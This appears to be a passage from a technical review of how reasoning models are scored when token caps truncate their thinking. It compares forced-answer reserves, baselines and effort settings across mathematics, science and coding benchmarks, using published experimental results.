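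Models can also do better than a blind guess without working out the answer. Ruling out two of four options raises the guessing credit from 5 points to 10. To measure how much models gain by elimination, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merged the options of several questions into one list, so that a model had to choose among plausible answers to all of them. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 38.8% to 27.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 88.7% to 81.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested.

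Chance is thus too low a baseline for judging whether the unfinished reasoning helped. The models in that study answered directly, with thinking off or at its lowest setting. Even Qwen3-8B scored well above the 25% that guessing would give on GPQA, and it scored 42.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. When Wang and colleagues forced answers with no reasoning, their seven models averaged 53.4% across five multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that gets 50% of its truncated questions right after forcing might have answered many of them correctly without reasoning.

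The trace's contribution to the score is the truncation rate times the difference between forced accuracy and no-reasoning accuracy on the truncated questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of responses to a four-option benchmark hit the cap. Forced answers to those questions are right 45% of the time, and answers without reasoning are right 35% of the time. Forcing raises the strict score by 9 points, but answering without reasoning would have raised it by 7, so the trace accounts for 2. Subtracting chance accuracy (25%) instead would overstate the trace's contribution as 4 points. No-reasoning accuracy on the whole benchmark would also be a misleading baseline, because the truncated questions are harder than the rest.

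A model that thinks on a short budget can score lower than it would without thinking. In the GSM8K test above, split budgets raised the score from 56.0% to 67.6%, but Qwen3-8B scored 87.0% in non-thinking mode with a cap of only 256 tokens. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) has a similar result for a model that reasons about images. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions with pictures, the model scored 68.9% without thinking, 61.6% with a budget of 1,024 tokens, 67.7% with 2,000 and 72.3% with 4,000. The budget there covers the whole output, so missing answers may explain part of the deficit at 1,024 and 2,000 tokens.

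Evaluators can measure the baseline by forcing an answer before any reasoning or by switching thinking off. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer before the first reasoning step and after every step, with the same marker and answer prefix each time. Only the trace differs, so the comparison isolates what the reasoning added. Switching thinking off is more practical, because it measures the score the evaluator could have had without reasoning. The two baselines can differ, and *S1Arena-MM* reports a gap of up to 6.4 points between empty-trace and thinking-off prompts.

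### Choosing the size

The reserve should be just large enough for forced answers to finish. Nie and colleagues weigh the effects of moving one token from the answer to the reasoning. A few more traces finish naturally, and accuracy on those traces rises from the forced level to the natural one. The remaining forced answers benefit slightly from the longer trace but have one token less to write in. Once they have enough room, losing that token does no harm, so the rest of the budget should go to reasoning.

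For MATH-500, Nie and colleagues place that point at about 256 to 512 answer tokens, and their larger setting allows 4,096 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. The evidence for the exact range is thin because the 512-token version, which did better in their comparison of the two answer budgets, also retried answers that were hard for the grader to parse.

The right size depends mostly on what the model has to write after the marker. The table compares the settings in several experiments.

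| Answer | Experiment | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | *S1Arena-MM* and *ThinkJev*, reading probabilities | 0 |
| Option letter | Wang and colleagues, two models | 4 |
| Option letter | Zavidnyi and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 16 |
| Letter and confidence rating | Wang and colleagues, five models | 48 |
| Number or short expression | Sun and colleagues | 25 |
| Number or short expression | Nie and colleagues, short pass after a cutoff | 32 |
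| Number | Zavidnyi and colleagues, AIME | 120 |
| Number | Nie and colleagues, GSM8K | 128 |
| Short solution | Nie and colleagues, MATH-500 | 256 or 512 |
| Worked solution | Xu and colleagues, mathematics | about 1,000 |
| Program | Xu and colleagues | about 1,000 |
| Program | Zavidnyi and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 1,024 |
| Program | *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* | at least 4,000 |

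Differences in the closing text explain much of the variation in reserve size among the mathematics experiments. Sun and colleagues supply an answer prefix, whereas Xu and colleagues use a bare marker and need room for a written solution. The same AIME problem might need a few dozen tokens with an answer prefix and several hundred without one.

If the reserve runs out before the program is finished, the program usually fails every test, even if the lines already written are good. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* points out that hard tasks can require both more planning and a longer program. A fixed reserve that suits the average task may therefore be too small for the tasks most likely to need forcing. Giving the program whatever remains of the total, as that paper does, avoids this problem but is practical only under a large cap. Under a cap of 2,000 tokens, a 1,000-token program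 reserve takes half the budget.

An oversized reserve does less harm when it is added on top of the cap, because it takes no tokens away from the reasoning. It may not increase token use much either. When Verma raised a cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, average use rose by only 2.9 tokens. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* stops reasoning after at most 4,096 tokens but lets the total reach 10,000, which leaves at least 5,904 for the answer to a mathematics problem. That is ample for any solution, but it also leaves room for the model to keep working after the marker, so its reasoning can exceed the stated limit.

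Verma recommends setting limits from measured completion lengths, counting reasoning and answer tokens separately where possible. To size a reserve, the evaluator can run a small sample, record how many tokens finished responses use after the marker, and choose a value near the top of that range. Forced answers may be slightly longer than natural ones. As Xu and colleagues reduced the total budget, their models' AIME solutions got slightly longer, while their code solutions stayed about the same length.

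Saved traces also let the evaluator compare several reserves directly, provided the prompt doesn't mention the limit. After one ordinary run at the full cap, the software can return to each trace that was still open at c − s and force an answer from that point. The ordinary run records which of those responses finished, so it supplies u, d and the unforced accuracies, and the forced answers supply the rest. Testing another reserve size requires no new reasoning, only processing the saved text and generating the extra answers.

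## Effects on mathematics benchmarks

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on all 500 problems of MATH-500 to measure what a separate answer budget adds. Their pipeline tries a quick answer first, so the easiest problems never reach the reasoning stage.

1. The model answers in non-thinking mode with a cap of 512 tokens. If it finishes, the pipeline keeps the answer. This happened on 216 problems.
2. The other 284 problems go to thinking mode with a budget of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If the response finishes, the pipeline keeps its answer.
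3. If the response hits the limit, the split-budget version gives the unfinished trace to the model in non-thinking mode, which has 256 tokens to answer. The baseline version generates nothing more, and the grader searches the unfinished text for an answer.

The paper calls the split-budget version IRIS and the baseline TOWN. For both, the grader uses the boxed answer if there is one, otherwise a stated final answer, and otherwise the last number in the text. In each run, the model generates one response per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The answer tokens are added to the cap, so at the smaller budget IRIS can generate up to 2,816 tokens per problem and TOWN up to 2,560.

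| Run on MATH-500 | Thinking budget | Answer allowance | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode, cap of 2,048 | none | whole cap | 68.4% | 585 |
| Thinking mode | 2,048 | shared | 54.8% | 1,706 |
| Pipeline, baseline | 2,048 | shared | 55.0% | 1,590 |
| Pipeline, split budget | 2,048 | 256 | 67.2% | 1,573 |
| Non-thinking mode, cap of 4,096 | none | whole cap | 68.6% | 684 |
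| Thinking mode | 4,096 | shared | 71.0% | 2,567 |
| Pipeline, baseline | 4,096 | shared | 71.8% | 2,565 |
| Pipeline, split budget | 4,096 | 256 | 74.0% | 2,401 |
| Pipeline, baseline for the version with retries | 4,096 | shared | 72.4% | 2,565 |
| Pipeline, split budget with retries | 4,096 | 512 | 78.8% | 2,645 |

The answer pass added 12.2 points at 2,048 tokens (336 correct answers instead of 275) but only 2.2 points at 4,096 (370 instead of 359). The version with 512 answer tokens and retries got 394 problems right, 32 more than its matched baseline. The paper is inconsistent about this version, because one appendix puts the gain from better extraction on the full benchmark at 0.4 points, while the main results show a gain of 4.8.

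### Why the gain shrinks

The gain equals the share of responses that were truncated times the average improvement on those responses. Nie and colleagues report truncation rates of 91.2% at 2,048 tokens and 55.3% at 4,096, as shares of the 284 problems that reached the reasoning stage. These rates correspond to 259 and 157 truncated responses, or 51.8% and 31.4% of the whole benchmark. The 12.2-point gain at 2,048 tokens is therefore an improvement of about 24 points per truncated response, rather than the 13 obtained by dividing by 91.2%.

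At 4,096 tokens, the 11 extra correct answers raise accuracy on truncated responses by only 7 points. If that improvement had stayed at 24 points, the overall gain would have been 7.4 points instead of 2.2. The lower truncation rate therefore explains about half of the fall in the overall gain, although the paper names it as the main cause.

The other half probably has two causes. One is that the grader found correct answers in a larger share of truncated responses without the answer pass, because longer traces more often contain a stated answer. The answer pass was right on 81 of the 157 truncated responses, so the grader must have found correct answers in about 70 of them without it, which left less for the pass to recover. The other is that the 256-token pass seems to have missed answers the model could have given. With 512 tokens and a retry, the gain returned to about 20 points per truncated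 response.

These per-response figures are correct only if both versions worked from the same traces. That is somewhat doubtful, because the split-budget version averaged fewer tokens at both budgets even though it adds a pass.

The answer pass would have shown a much larger gain at 4,096 tokens under a strict grader that scored unfinished responses as zero. All 81 of its correct answers would have counted as gains, adding 16.2 points.

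Nie and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes from switching the model to non-thinking mode, since extra tokens in thinking mode would only extend the reasoning. In a pilot with 64 truncated traces, the non-thinking pass got 44 right, while the parser, which doesn't generate an answer, got 24. A fair test of the switch would also include closing the trace with the end-of-thinking marker and letting the model answer in place, as most answer reserves do. Without that comparison, the benefit could come from asking the model for an answer in any mode.

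Comparisons between separate runs need more caution than comparisons within a single run. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a cap of 2,048 tokens scored 54.8% on one type of GPU and 44.0% on another. In non-thinking mode, two runs on the same 200 problems scored 69.5% and 60.0%. Nie and colleagues attribute such gaps to rounding differences, which can change one token and then everything after it. The split-budget and baseline runs on the full benchmark used the same hardware, so this problem affects them less.

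### Thinking and non-thinking modes

At 2,048 tokens, non-thinking mode scored highest, at 68.4%, compared with 67.2% for the split-budget pipeline and 54.8% for ordinary thinking mode. It solved only six more problems than the pipeline but used little more than a third as many tokens. The pipeline's answer pass recovered most of the accuracy lost to truncation, but not enough to justify the extra tokens used for reasoning.

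The ranking changed at 4,096 tokens. Non-thinking mode solved just one more problem with the larger cap, while thinking mode rose to 71.0% and the split-budget pipeline to 74.0%.

The formula for finished and truncated responses also gives the point at which thinking overtakes non-thinking. Thinking mode wins when the share of responses that finish is larger than:

(non-thinking accuracy − accuracy of truncated responses) / (accuracy of finished responses − accuracy of truncated responses)

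With a cap of 512 tokens on GSM8K, about 91% of Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode responses would have to finish for thinking mode to match non-thinking mode. This share is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), where 93.1% is the accuracy of non-thinking mode, 99.0% is the accuracy of thinking-mode responses that finish, and 31.8% is the accuracy of those that are truncated. Only 37.4% finished, so thinking mode scored 36 points lower. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished and both modes scored 93.1%, but thinking mode used an average of 744 tokens and non-thinking mode used 153. Forcing an answer raises the accuracy of truncated responses, so fewer responses have to finish for thinking mode to match non-thinking mode.

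On GSM8K, adding a thinking stage to the same pipeline lowered accuracy unless the model also had tokens reserved for the answer. Nie and colleagues capped the non-thinking attempt at 256 tokens, and 148 of the 1,319 problems hit that cap. Extracting answers from the unfinished text gave 48 correct on those 148 problems, for an overall accuracy of 87.5%. Sending them to thinking mode with 512 tokens and no answer pass gave 28 correct (86.0% overall), and adding a 128-token answer pass raised that to 100 (91.4% overall).

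A model can also use its tokens for several short attempts instead of one long one. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues drew five non-thinking responses per problem, each capped at 1,024 tokens, and took the most common answer. This method scored 76.6% with an average of 2,685 tokens. The strongest split-budget version scored 78.8% with an average of 2,645, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

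However, the two methods failed on different problems. On 85 problems, fewer than three of the five short answers agreed. Voting was right on 16.5% of these, and the split-budget pipeline was right on 57.6%. A rule that used the vote when at least three answers agreed, and the pipeline otherwise, scored 83.6% with 3,499 tokens.

### The figure of under 6%

In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K run at 512 tokens, 37.4% of thinking-mode responses finished and 99.0% of those were correct, so finished responses alone give 37% accuracy. The paper states that without help from the answer extractor, accuracy would fall from 56.9% to under 6%, which can't be right if "help" means reading answers from unfinished responses.

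The figure probably comes from a formatting rule. Only 6.1% of the outputs contained a "Final answer" marker, and 93.8% of those were correct, so 5.7% of all outputs were both marked and correct. A grader that required the marker would reject most finished responses along with the unfinished ones.

The same rule would also drastically lower the non-thinking score. At 256 tokens, non-thinking mode scored 87.5%, but only 0.6% of its outputs contained the marker. The marker rate therefore reflects how often the model uses a phrase and is a poor measure of truncation.

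The paper uses the figure to dismiss early stopping, on the grounds that interrupted traces rarely contain an answer. But the lack of an answer is a reason to ask the model for one, and the figure doesn't show what the model would say if asked.

### Forced stops on AIME 2024

Muennighoff and colleagues measured forced stops on a much harder set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They trained versions of their 32-billion-parameter model to follow a length limit in the prompt, given either in tokens or in steps of roughly 100 tokens. They ran each version once unforced, so the model could think past its limit, and once forced, so the software ended the reasoning at the limit and the model answered.

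| Limit in the prompt | Thinking tokens, unforced | Accuracy, unforced | Thinking tokens, forced | Answer tokens, forced | Accuracy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 15 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 15 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 tokens | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 142 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 tokens | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 722 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 tokens | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 691 | 40.0% |
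| 16 steps | 7,252 | 33.3% | 1,517 | 1,111 | 23.3% |
| 32 steps | 6,277 | 23.3% | 2,963 | 788 | 23.3% |
| 64 steps | 5,396 | 33.3% | 4,636 | 799 | 33.3% |
| 128 steps | 5,552 | 36.7% | 5,409 | 794 | 36.7% |
| 256 steps | 7,551 | 33.3% | 7,551 | 754 | 33.3% |

The unforced runs in the table weren't truncated, so the table shows how much accuracy early stopping loses, but not how much a reserve gains over a plain cutoff. Readers have to infer that gain from the token counts. At the 2,048-token limit, the forced traces averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, so all 30 reached the limit. A plain cutoff would have left no finished responses, and a strict grader would have given a score of zero. The forced answers got nine problems right, as many as the model solved when it averaged more than 7,000 thinking tokens.

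When forced to answer at 1,024 tokens, the model got one problem right, compared with eight when it could keep going. A score of 30% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 8 points, so the exact position of the jump between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens is uncertain. The drop from eight correct answers to one is harder to attribute to chance.

Answer length may explain part of the difference between the scores at the tightest token limit and the tightest step limit. After 1,024 thinking tokens, one version of the model wrote an answer of about 15 tokens and scored 3.3%. After 16 steps (1,517 tokens), the other version wrote an answer of about 1,111 tokens, which left room for more working, and scored 23.3%. The comparison is only suggestive because the two versions also differed in training and amount of thinking, but it shows why a reasoning limit alone doesn't describe how much work the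 model did.

Forcing a final answer made almost no difference when the token limit was generous. Muennighoff and colleagues capped the reasoning of their main model, s1-32B, at about 30,000 tokens so that it could still give a best guess when it got stuck in a loop. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500, or two more problems out of 500, and stayed at 50.0% on AIME 2024.

### A model without training for forced stops

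The models that follow length instructions were trained with length limits. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model that was not trained to answer from interrupted reasoning. They varied its thinking budget and allowed up to 1,000 tokens for the solution. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 problems was as follows:

| Thinking budget | Solution budget | Accuracy |
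|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| no tight limit | no tight limit | 41.0% |

One pass over 30 problems can't produce a score of 2.1%, so the scores must be averages over several attempts. They rise steadily with the thinking budget, but at 4,000 total tokens the model is still less than half as accurate as normal. Reserving tokens for the solution can't make up for the missing reasoning on problems this hard.

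Xu and colleagues give no matching scores for a plain cutoff, only the ranking reported earlier, which puts separate budgets first and a plain cutoff last. They conclude that the written solution matters and that the "Final Answer" method neglects it. This conclusion fits the long answers after 16 steps in the s1 experiment. A model that writes out a solution to a hard problem can still finish a calculation, instead of having to give a number at once.

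Some of the shortfall comes from how the model writes the solution, not from the trace. When a version trained for forced stops wrote solutions from the 500-token traces of the version without that training, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 10.8%.

### Answers from part of a finished trace

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut each reasoning trace at a fraction of its own length rather than at a fixed token limit. They first let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finish its reasoning on MATH-500, which took an average of about 2,391 tokens per problem. They then kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a closing text that begins "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer".

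Their main measure was retention, the share of originally correct problems that the model still got right from the shortened trace. Retention was over 90% with three-quarters of the trace, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter. The last figure is roughly consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that the typical Qwen3-4B trace settled on its answer about a fifth of the way through.

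A reserve inside the cap interrupts some responses that would have finished, and retention helps to estimate how many correct answers this loses. On MATH-500, cutting off the last quarter of a trace would lose fewer than one in ten correct answers, and cutting off the second half would lose about one in four.

But retention is a poor predictor of the gain, because every trace in the test had finished and the measure excludes problems the model got wrong. Responses that hit a cap are usually on harder problems, and the first half of what would have been the full trace may contain much less of the solution. An evaluator also can't stop a live run at 75% of its trace, because the full length is unknown until the trace ends.

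Han and colleagues also found that shortening a trace turned some wrong answers into right ones, and they conclude that suitable limits improve overall accuracy. Given their figures, that is unlikely for most of the cuts they tried. The same model scores 92.0% on MATH-500 in their main results, which is 460 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Losing a quarter of the right answers would add 115 errors, so correcting all 40 wrong answers wouldn't make up for it. When the trace is cut to 75% of its length, overall accuracy could in principle improve, but only if the model loses few right answers and corrects many of its errors.

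### Easy and hard problems, tight and generous caps

Under a tight cap, many responses on an easy benchmark run out of tokens before answering, and the answers forced from them are often right. On the 148 GSM8K problems above, the answer pass got two-thirds right after only 512 thinking tokens. But the model can also solve most easy problems without reasoning, so non-thinking mode is the baseline for comparison. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in a pre-registered test of the larger Qwen3-32B, which scored 98.3% without thinking and 60.0% with it on 120 GSM8K problems with a cap of 512 tokens.

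On AIME, a tight cap also truncates nearly every response, but the forced answers are much less accurate because the model hasn't done enough of the reasoning. Two very different models both scored close to zero, one with 3.3% after 1,024 tokens and the other with 4.8% after 1,000.

High token caps shrink the gain from forcing an answer on both MATH-500 and AIME, for different reasons. On MATH-500, few responses still hit the cap. On AIME, some may still hit it, as about one in ten did in Althoubi's runs at 32,768 tokens, but a model that hasn't finished by then may be looping or on the wrong track, so its forced answer is less likely to be right. The unchanged AIME score of 50.0% for s1-32B fits this explanation, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a small gain.

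A token cap that is generous for one model can be tight for another. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues measured a median response of 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The larger Qwen3.5-27B hit a cap of 4,096 tokens on 53 of 200 GSM8K problems. With that cap, it scored 87.5% in thinking mode and 98.0% without thinking.

A reserve should also have more answers to recover when traces are longer. On MATH-500, with 4,096 thinking tokens and 512 for the answer, Nie and colleagues report that the split-budget pipeline raised Qwen3.5-27B from 45.0% to 79.5%, averaged over three samples of 200 problems. The size of this gain is doubtful because they reconstructed the baseline by subtracting a reported gap from the split-budget score, and a separate sample of 100 problems implies a smaller gain. In that sample, 71 responses hit the limit and the answer pass improved accuracy on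 those by 36 points, which implies an overall gain of about 26 points instead of 34.5.

That model needed more thinking tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it hit the limit on all 167 MATH-500 problems that reached its reasoning stage. A version of the pipeline with up to three answer rounds scored 20.0%, below the 23.5% the model scored in non-thinking mode with 512 tokens.

Many of the absolute scores are now dated. The 50.0% for s1-32B on AIME 2024 was a strong result for an open model in January 2025, but the four models in Althoubi's 2026 study got more than 70% of their AIME responses right. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also date from early 2025. The MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-8B mostly reflect its small token budgets, since the smaller Qwen3-4B reached a natural accuracy of 93.9% with 16,384 tokens.

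Tight token caps still lower the scores of newer models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on AIME 2025 showed. The forced-stop mathematics experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their recovery rates may not apply to models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

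## Effects on science questions and on code

The forced answers in the mathematics experiments were mostly numbers and short expressions. Answers on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are single letters, so a forced letter takes few tokens and is sometimes right by luck. Most programming benchmarks require a whole program, which needs a large reserve and is almost never right by luck when forced.

### Multiple-choice questions at set limits

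Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 500 from MMLU-Pro, whose subjects include law and history as well as the sciences. Each model wrote a full trace, which the software then checked at cutoffs of 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. If the model had finished by a given cutoff, its own answer counted. Otherwise the software closed the trace there and took the most probable option letter.

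On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192 and 76.8% with full traces. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 37.4% without reasoning and 62.6% with full traces. The published percentages also give the number of questions behind each score, and readers can use these numbers to calculate what a plain cutoff would have scored.

| Benchmark | Limit | Unfinished questions | Right when forced | Right when left to finish | Score without forcing | Score with forcing |
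|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | 196 | 82 | 122 | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2,048 | 152 | 67 | 85 | 19.7% | 53.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8,192 | 37 | 11 | 18 | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 512 | 403 | 211 | 295 | 17.8% | 60.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,048 | 155 | 78 | 108 | 55.2% | 70.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8,192 | 29 | 15 | 16 | 73.6% | 76.6% |

Most of the 41-point gain on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens has little to do with reasoning. The model scores 37.4% when it answers immediately, so 512 tokens of reasoning added only 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, the same amount of reasoning added almost 10.

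At a limit of 8,192 tokens, forced answers were right on 11 of the 37 unfinished GPQA Diamond questions. Guessing among four options would have got about nine right, and the model solved 18 when it could keep reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, forced answers were right on 15 of the 29 unfinished questions, almost as many as the model solved when it could keep reasoning. Guessing among ten options would have got about three right. Although these samples are small, they suggest that forced answers at this limit were close to guesses on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU-Pro.

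The gpt-oss models write shorter traces, so the same limits affect them less. At 2,048 tokens, gpt-oss-120b had not finished 24% of the GPQA questions and 4% of the MMLU-Pro questions. With forced answers for those questions, it scored 67.7% overall on GPQA and 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, within about two points of its full-trace scores.

Taking the most probable letter is a little artificial, because an ordinary reserve makes the model write something. Carlon and colleagues therefore also ran Qwen3-14B with a written answer, inserting Qwen's own sentence about limited time and allowing up to 16 tokens for the answer. At 512 and 2,048 tokens, the two methods' scores differed by less than one point on both benchmarks. About 3% of the written MMLU-Pro answers contained no letter the grader could read.

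The seven models in Wang and colleagues' study are mostly newer and averaged 88.3% on GPQA Diamond with full reasoning. Forcing an answer after 1,500 tokens lowered that average to 72.9%, but lowered their MMLU-Pro average only from 86.1% to 84.3%. Question difficulty probably explains much of this difference. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with difficulty ratings, forcing an answer lowered scores by 1.6 points on easy questions, 4.6 on medium ones and 15.6 on hard ones. Nearly all the hard questions in the sample were from science or engineering.

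A reserve could recover almost nothing when these models had generous token limits. Only 68 of about 15,400 runs ended without a valid answer. The longest runs had 64,000 tokens, and forcing answers at that limit raised the average score over five benchmarks from 76.9% to 77.1%.

### How much the trace contributes

The model might choose a forced letter from the question alone, without using the unfinished trace. To test this, Carlon and colleagues replaced the trace with other text of the same length and forced the answer again. The table gives accuracy averaged over the limits and both benchmarks.

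| Text before the forced answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in random order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| A trace for a different question | 34% | 21% |

Replacing a model's trace with reasoning about another question lowered both models' scores by about 18 points, so the forced answer depends on what the trace contains. The right trace helps by less than that, however, because the wrong trace lowered scores more than random tokens did, probably by steering the model towards an answer to the other question. Compared with random tokens, the model's own trace raised scores by about 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for gpt-oss-20b.

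An earlier study from the same group, *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), supports this reading. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues ran the same five models on GPQA Diamond and all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer with a letter at each cut. Compared with no reasoning, full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random tokens changed it by −3.9 to +4.2 points, which makes them a roughly neutral baseline. A trace from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points.

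Accuracy on the science questions rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace, whereas answers in the mathematics experiments typically settled much earlier. Hard science questions may take longer to work out, but the multiple-choice format can also delay the point at which the model gives the correct letter.

Ballon and colleagues print a GPQA question that describes four planets, labelled a to d, and asks which is the densest. The answer options list the planets in a different order, so option C is planet b and option D is planet c. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b first works out that planet c is the densest and then matches it to option D. If the software stopped the model between those two steps, the model could give the wrong letter even though it had identified the right planet.

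More reasoning also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Between 7% and 11% of GPQA questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full trace, as did 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. Carlon and colleagues report a related result for traces on which Qwen3-14B ended up wrong. Stopping those traces at 512 tokens gave the right letter 30% of the time on GPQA Diamond, hardly better than chance, and 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On MMLU-Pro, at least, stopping early seems to have saved some right answers that further reasoning would have changed.

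Reading the letter can also fail. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, about 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained the `\boxed{}` command, which made the model likely to begin its answer with a box when the software expected a bare letter. The forced letter was then skewed towards A, and accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. Qwen3-8B ended up scoring lower than the 4-billion-parameter model. When Carlon and colleagues used the answers the models wrote themselves, the larger model scored higher on both benchmarks.

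### Low effort against interrupted high effort

An evaluator with a tight token cap can also lower the model's reasoning effort instead of cutting it off. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal length. For each question, they counted the reasoning tokens the low- or medium-effort run used before it stopped on its own. They then cut the high-effort run at that length and read an answer letter from both traces in the same way.

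| Model and benchmark | Low effort, finished | High effort, cut at that length | Medium effort, finished | High effort, cut at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 55.9% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 41.4% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 54.9% |

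The lower-effort run, which finished, scored higher every time, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The comparison somewhat favours that run, because the stopping point was where it had just reached a conclusion. A fixed stop at 512 tokens removes that advantage, and lower effort still scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher.

Most of low effort's lead came from finishing earlier. In the largest case, gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, low effort beat high effort by 19.0 points at 512 tokens. Of those points, 15.8 came from questions on which only the low-effort run had finished reasoning, and 3.2 came from questions on which neither run had. Across all eight comparisons, questions on which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the differences on those questions was statistically clear. Unfinished traces were therefore about equally useful at either setting.

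The gap was wider on Omni-MATH-2, a set of olympiad-style problems with no answer options, where a model can't fall back on the most plausible option. gpt-oss-120b scored 61.2% at low effort, and its high-effort traces scored 19.2% when cut at the same length.

High effort can still be more accurate when the model has enough tokens to finish, so the best setting depends on the token cap. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 194 GPQA questions at several effort levels. It scored 85.1% at low effort, using an average of 559 output tokens, and 88.1% at high effort, using 2,006. With a cap of about 600 tokens, an evaluator testing a similar model would probably get better results from low effort than from cutting off high-effort traces.

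Prompts are a weaker substitute for an effort setting. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512 reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, it stayed within the limit 1.9% of the time. Such prompts shortened its traces by 12% to 17%, but at equal limits they changed accuracy by only −0.9 to +2.0 points. A request to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly worked better. On MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% and the share of finished runs from 20.3% to 36.4%. Accuracy on unfinished traces also rose by about 2.7 points. In a separate set of runs with less complete records, the same request lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2 to 3 points at limits of 8,192 tokens and above.

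### A second model as the reader

In Wang and colleagues' study, much of the accuracy of Jev, the second model that read the unfinished traces, came from its own ability. The table shows how much for each benchmark, averaged over the seven reasoning models. The middle two columns are for a limit of 1,500 tokens. MedQA and MedXpertQA are sets of medical questions.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Forced answer | Jev with the trace | Jev with the question only |
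|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 88.3% | 72.9% | about 82% | 78.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 84.3% | about 87% | 84.5% |

On GPQA Diamond, Jev scored higher without any trace than the reasoning models did with 1,500 tokens of their own work. Reading the trace raised Jev's score by only about 4 points. On MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, Jev with a partial trace scored higher than the reasoning models' complete runs, so its score can't be an estimate of what those models would have achieved.

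The trace helped most clearly on MedXpertQA, where it raised Jev's score from 32.2% to 49.9%. The first tenth of the trace alone added 8.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, the first tenth made no useful difference (−0.4 points), but the full trace added 10.9 points.

A comparison with the two GPT-6 Luna interfaces, which read the same traces, suggests that Jev's lead comes from starting with more right answers and keeping slightly more of them after reading an early fragment. Jev was no better at learning from a finished trace. On questions that all three readers got wrong without a trace, they got 34.2%, 34.0% and 33.7% right once they saw the end of the reasoning.

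Bad reasoning can also influence a different model that reads it. Ballon and colleagues took cases where a model's forced answer was wrong and gave its partial traces to a second, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when given the first 20% of a trace, the second model repeated the wrong answer in 28% to 51% of cases, depending on the pair of models. When given 80%, it did so in 50% to 66%. Letting the second model continue reasoning before it answered reduced this repetition but didn't eliminate it.

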